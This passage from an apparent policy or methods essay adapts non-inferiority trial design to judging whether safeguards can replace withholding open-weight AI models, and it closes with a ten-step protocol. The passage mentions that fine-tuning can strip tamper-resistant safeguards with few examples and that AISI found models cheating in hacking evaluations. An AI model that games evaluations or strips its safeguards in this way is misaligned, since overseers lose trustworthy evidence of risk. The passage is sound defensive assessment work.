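The same data can support opposite conclusions, depending on how much of withholding's effect the alternative has to keep.

| Share of the effect to keep | Margin | First study (upper end 17.1) | Larger study (upper end 13.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | Pass | Pass |
| 80% | 14 | Fail | Pass |
| 90% | 7 | Fail | Fail |

At 90 per cent, the estimated difference of 10 already exceeds the margin, so more data would help only if the estimate fell. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European Union's medicines regulator, strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after the trial, because it is hard to prove that the data didn't influence the choice.

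A margin of 14 keeps 80 per cent of the effect but lets exposure rise from 20 to 34, an increase of 70 per cent. An assessor should state the margin both ways, because people may accept one description and reject the other.

In trials of heart drugs, researchers usually require a new drug to keep half of the older one's effect, partly because a stricter margin would make the trials impossibly large. Trial size is a weak reason to accept a large loss of protection when the harm is a pandemic. The FDA generally expects a stricter margin when failure is irreversible, and allows a looser one when the new drug has other advantages, such as fewer side effects. The benefits of open weights should also be counted in the margin. An assessor who values them highly can set a looser margin and say so, instead of letting those benefits influence the exposure estimates.

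### Estimating what withholding achieves

A drug company can look up placebo trials of the older treatment, but nobody has run such a trial for withholding. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. The cautious estimate of 70 would therefore have to come from the exposure formula, which has uncertain inputs, or from a new study that includes a group with no protective measure.

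The effect also differs between groups of people. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how quickly each group finds an adequate substitute when a developer withholds a model. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate λ and the model would add capability q, then publication increases the group's expected capability after t years by

q × e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. At these rates, publication adds 39 per cent of q to the adversaries' expected capability after one year and 50 per cent of q to the defenders'. For opportunists with no other route to the capability, it adds nearly all of q. Withholding would therefore prevent most of the exposure from opportunists and much less of the exposure from sophisticated adversaries, but it would also hold back some defenders.

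These rates are assumptions. When Commey varied 13 inputs, each of four release policies came out best under some combination of values, and how often each did depended heavily on the ranges he allowed. A model like this is useful for finding which input matters most, but it can't replace measuring it.

An overall score can hide differences between classes of actor. An alternative might pass on average by stopping thousands of opportunists while doing nothing about ten organised groups, so it should have to pass a separate test for each class, with a margin for each. Zhang and colleagues show that these tests don't need a stricter statistical threshold, because an alternative that is unsafe for one class still has to pass the test for that class. Requiring it to pass every test does make passing harder, since a good alternative with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of three independent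 tests has only a 51 per cent chance of passing all three.

### What goes wrong with AI models

Doctors can switch a patient back to the older drug. Zhang and colleagues' procedure likewise keeps the old model ready and returns to it whenever a new one fails. Developers lose that option once they publish a model's weights, so they have to finish the comparison before release. The alternative's score is therefore always partly a forecast from hosted use, laboratory tests or other models, and sampling error accounts for only part of its uncertainty.

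Large numbers of users can also give a false sense of precision. Suppose a study follows 1,000 users of each of four models. People who use the same model have its strengths, reputation and safeguards in common, so their results tend to be alike. If ρ measures that likeness from 0 to 1, and m is the number of users per model, the study is worth only

4,000 / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent observations. With ρ at 0.1, that is about 40. Following a million users of each model would barely change the figure, because the study would still cover only four models. If a developer studies one release, it has one observation of how a release turns out.

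Substitutes change the baseline. Drug regulators assume that the older treatment still works as well as it did in earlier trials, and they worry when standard treatment has changed since. The FDA cites a class of heart-failure drugs that were shown to work before other medicines became standard, so nobody knows how much they add today. AI changes much faster than medicine. Suppose a rival's model cuts every exposure figure in the worked example to a tenth, leaving 10 with no measure and 2 under withholding. Publishing with no protection would then add only 8 units, well below the old margin of 14. An assessor should therefore fix the share of the effect to be kept and recalculate the margin whenever a substitute appears. Here the margin would fall to 1.4.

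A substitute for a withheld model could be a rebuilt version of it rather than another published model. AISI has tested whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. To the extent that they can, withholding the weights of such tools prevents less than it used to.

Catastrophes are too rare for an assessor to estimate their risk by counting them. If developers have published 20 comparable models without one, the risk per release could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Bringing that limit below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe. The assessor therefore has to measure something more common, such as how many steps of a harmless stand-in task people complete. The EMA prefers graded measures of this kind to recording only success or failure, because they detect differences better. However,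 the link between completed steps and a catastrophe remains an assumption.

The last problem, and the easiest to miss, is that careless work can help a drug company that runs a non-inferiority trial, because anything that blurs the distinction between the two groups makes their results look alike. In an ordinary drug trial, careless work tends to hurt the company by hiding a real benefit. If 30 per cent of each group in the first study above had actually experienced the other group's conditions, perhaps because participants shared files, withholding would have scored 23 and the alternative 27. The difference would have shrunk from 10 to 4 and the upper end of the interval would have fallen from 17.1 to about 11.1, so the alternative would have passed instead of failing.

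The best safeguard is to include a third group with no protective measure, a design the EMA considers scientifically ideal. Drug researchers often can't use it because it would be wrong to give seriously ill patients a placebo, but AI researchers can if they keep the work in a secure laboratory or use a harmless model. If the unprotected group does no better at the forbidden task than the group facing withholding, the study could not have detected a bad alternative, so a pass is not evidence that the alternative works.

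### Study designs from strongest to weakest

The designs below are ordered by how well each separates the measure's effect from other influences. This is not a ranking by relevance, because the strongest designs provide the least evidence about determined misusers.

| Design | What makes it convincing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial on a harmless defect or skill | Chance decides who faces which measure | Participants mean no harm |
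| Phased roll-out | Chance decides when each group gets the measure | Users move between groups |
| Comparison of similar models | Real releases and real users | Developers chose which models to publish |
| Red-team exercise | Testers try hard to get past the measure | Few testers, artificial conditions |
| Structured expert judgement | Covers cases that nobody can test | Rests on opinion |

The trials suggested earlier for notices and patches compare one version of a measure with another. To include withholding, a developer could train a small, harmless model with an invented skill that people can't get elsewhere, such as decoding a made-up cipher. The developer would randomly assign organisations to a plain download, a download with the milder measure, or a hosted service that blocks the skill. Three months later, it would offer a prize to anyone who could decode a new message, giving people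 a reason to get round the measure. All three exposure figures would come from one study. The result would apply best to opportunists, since few people would take serious risks for a small prize.

In a phased roll-out, every group eventually gets the measure, but researchers randomise the order. A hosting site could introduce a new warning for one group of models each month and use the remaining groups as the comparison. A developer with ten harmless specialised models could publish their weights in random order. The models still available only through its hosted service would represent withholding. Comparing groups within the same month would remove the effect of outside events, such as a rival's release. Researchers can't phase in one model's release country by country, because people elsewhere could download the weights as soon as they were published in the first country.

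When models have not been randomly assigned to be published or withheld, researchers can compare a published model with a withheld one of similar ability. The main danger is that developers tend to publish models they already consider safe, which would make the milder measure look good even if it did nothing. There are also very few models to compare. With only four pairs, the multiplier in the confidence interval rises from 1.96 to 3.18. The interval for the larger study in the worked example would then have an upper end of 15.7, and the study would fail.

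In a red-team exercise, skilled testers act like misusers. Each tester should be randomly assigned to one condition (no measure, the alternative or withholding), and all should get the same time and budget. Testers assigned to the alternative must be free to fine-tune the weights, because a real misuser would be. AISI has found that the usual caps on an AI agent's computing change its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A low cap could leave testers stuck at the same point under all three conditions. AISI also found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so someone has to check how each result was obtained.

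A red team's success under the alternative is strong evidence against it, but even in a careful exercise, a failure might only mean that the testers ran out of time or ideas. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic admitted that extensive testing could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Red-team exercises are still usually the most useful evidence available about organised misusers, who don't volunteer for trials.

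### Expert judgement and the UK ratings

For some questions, such as how many criminal groups would try to use a model, an assessor may have only informed opinion. A well-known example of such opinion is the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, published on 29 August 2025, which rates techniques for monitoring and reducing the risks of open models.

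The institute considered filtering the training data to reduce the risk, and auditing with full access to the weights to measure it, among the most important techniques. It thought that ending downloads of a harmful model could still slow its spread, and that withholding a high-risk model could be a strong defence.

The ratings are the "best guesses" of technical researchers on the institute's Safeguards team. The institute described no formal procedure for reaching them and warned that future research could change its judgement. Part of the evidence for filtering came from *Deep Ignorance*, a study the institute had helped to run. The raters knew that work well, which is useful, but an outside panel might have been less impressed by it. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

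The ratings are a sensible guide to what a developer should try first. They can't show whether a technique protects nearly as well as withholding, because they are general and don't measure how much exposure remains for a particular model and group of misusers.

Those numbers would come from a structured exercise with about ten experts, some from outside AI. Each would separately estimate exposure with no measure, under the alternative and under withholding, and give a range they are 90 per cent sure contains the true value. The organiser would include some questions with known answers, such as the results of unpublished trials, and give more weight to experts whose ranges contained the truth about nine times in ten. The experts would then read one another's reasons and revise their estimates. The assessor should use the spread of their answers as a range for testing the decision, not as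 a standard error, because experts who have read the same papers do not give independent estimates.

### Testing several measures together

Developers often propose combining safeguards, such as filtered training data, vetted downloads and monitoring by hosting companies. Zhang describes the usual comparison to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers the holes in the others, but this works only if the safeguards have different weaknesses.

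Suppose that three measures fail against 50, 40 and 30 per cent of misusers. Multiplying these rates suggests that only 6 per cent get past all three:

0.50 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.06

But multiplying is wrong if the same people get past several measures, as they might with vetting and monitoring. Suppose that 20 of every 100 misusers are skilled enough to get past all three measures. For the overall failure rates to stay at 50, 40 and 30 per cent, the measures must fail against 37.5, 25 and 12.5 per cent of the other 80. About one of those 80 gets past all three, so the total is about 21 per cent, more than three times the 6 per cent that multiplying gives. If we don't know how the failures overlap, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 30 per cent.

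One action can also defeat several measures. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, undo a patch and weaken other protections in the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), recent research reversed safeguards designed to resist tampering with fewer than 100 training examples. Anyone who obtains a leaked file avoids both the vetting and the contract terms that came with it.

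The assessor should therefore test the bundle as a single option, with the same testers facing all its measures in the order a real misuser would. This gives one exposure score to compare with one margin. If the developer also wants to know which measures are worth keeping, it can repeat the test with one measure left out each time. With three measures, that means testing four versions of the bundle instead of all eight combinations. The groups with no measures and with withholding are still needed. The FDA describes a simpler "add-on" design for drugs, in which every patient gets the standard treatment and only some also get the new one. Similarly, every tester could receive the filtered model, and only half would also have to get past vetting.

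Testing many bundles also raises the chance that one passes by luck. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, all 100 candidate models were slightly too harmful, but in 97.5 per cent of trials a search through them on the same test data found one that passed. Dividing the permitted error rate among the candidates reduced this to 3.0 per cent. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing one bundle in early tests, freezing it, and testing it again with new participants.

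### A one-page protocol

1. State the aim, including the people, the harm and the period. Record who must prove what, and what happens if the result is unclear.
2. Describe withholding as it would really work, with its likely leaks and substitutes. Describe the alternative as one complete bundle, and name who will run it and pay for it.
3. List the classes of actor, with a range for the number of people in each.
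4. Choose a graded measure of exposure, and explain how it relates to the harm.
5. Estimate exposure with no measure and under withholding. Take the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for the difference as withholding's effect.
6. Decide what share of that effect the alternative must keep in each class, and calculate the margins. Publish them with the date and the reasons.
7. Choose the strongest design that is safe. Set the sample size, and fix how many times anyone may check the results. Five evenly spaced checks would raise the chance of a false pass from 2.5 to about 7 per cent unless the threshold is stricter.
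8. Freeze the model and the bundle. Test them alongside withholding and no measure, and count people or copies that the study loses track of as unprotected.
9. Calculate the upper end of the interval for each class. The alternative passes only if every one is below its margin.
10. Let an outside reviewer check the data, and publish the result even if the alternative fails. Set a date on which the result expires.

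The developer should also publish its stopping rules before the release, while it can still follow all of them.

| If this happens | Then |
|---|---|
| The upper end is above the margin in any class | Keep withholding; test a revised bundle with new participants |
| The group with no measure does not do clearly better at the forbidden task than the group facing withholding | Discard any pass; find out whether the study is too weak or withholding prevents little |
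| A tester facing the alternative completes the whole stand-in task for a mass-casualty harm | Stop the release, even if the average passes |
| The training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release change materially | Repeat the affected tests, as Tse and colleagues recommend |
| A comparable model appears before the release | Recalculate withholding's effect and the margins |
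| Monitoring after release finds more exposure than the upper end predicted | Postpone larger versions and successors, stop official downloads, and warn defenders and hosting companies |
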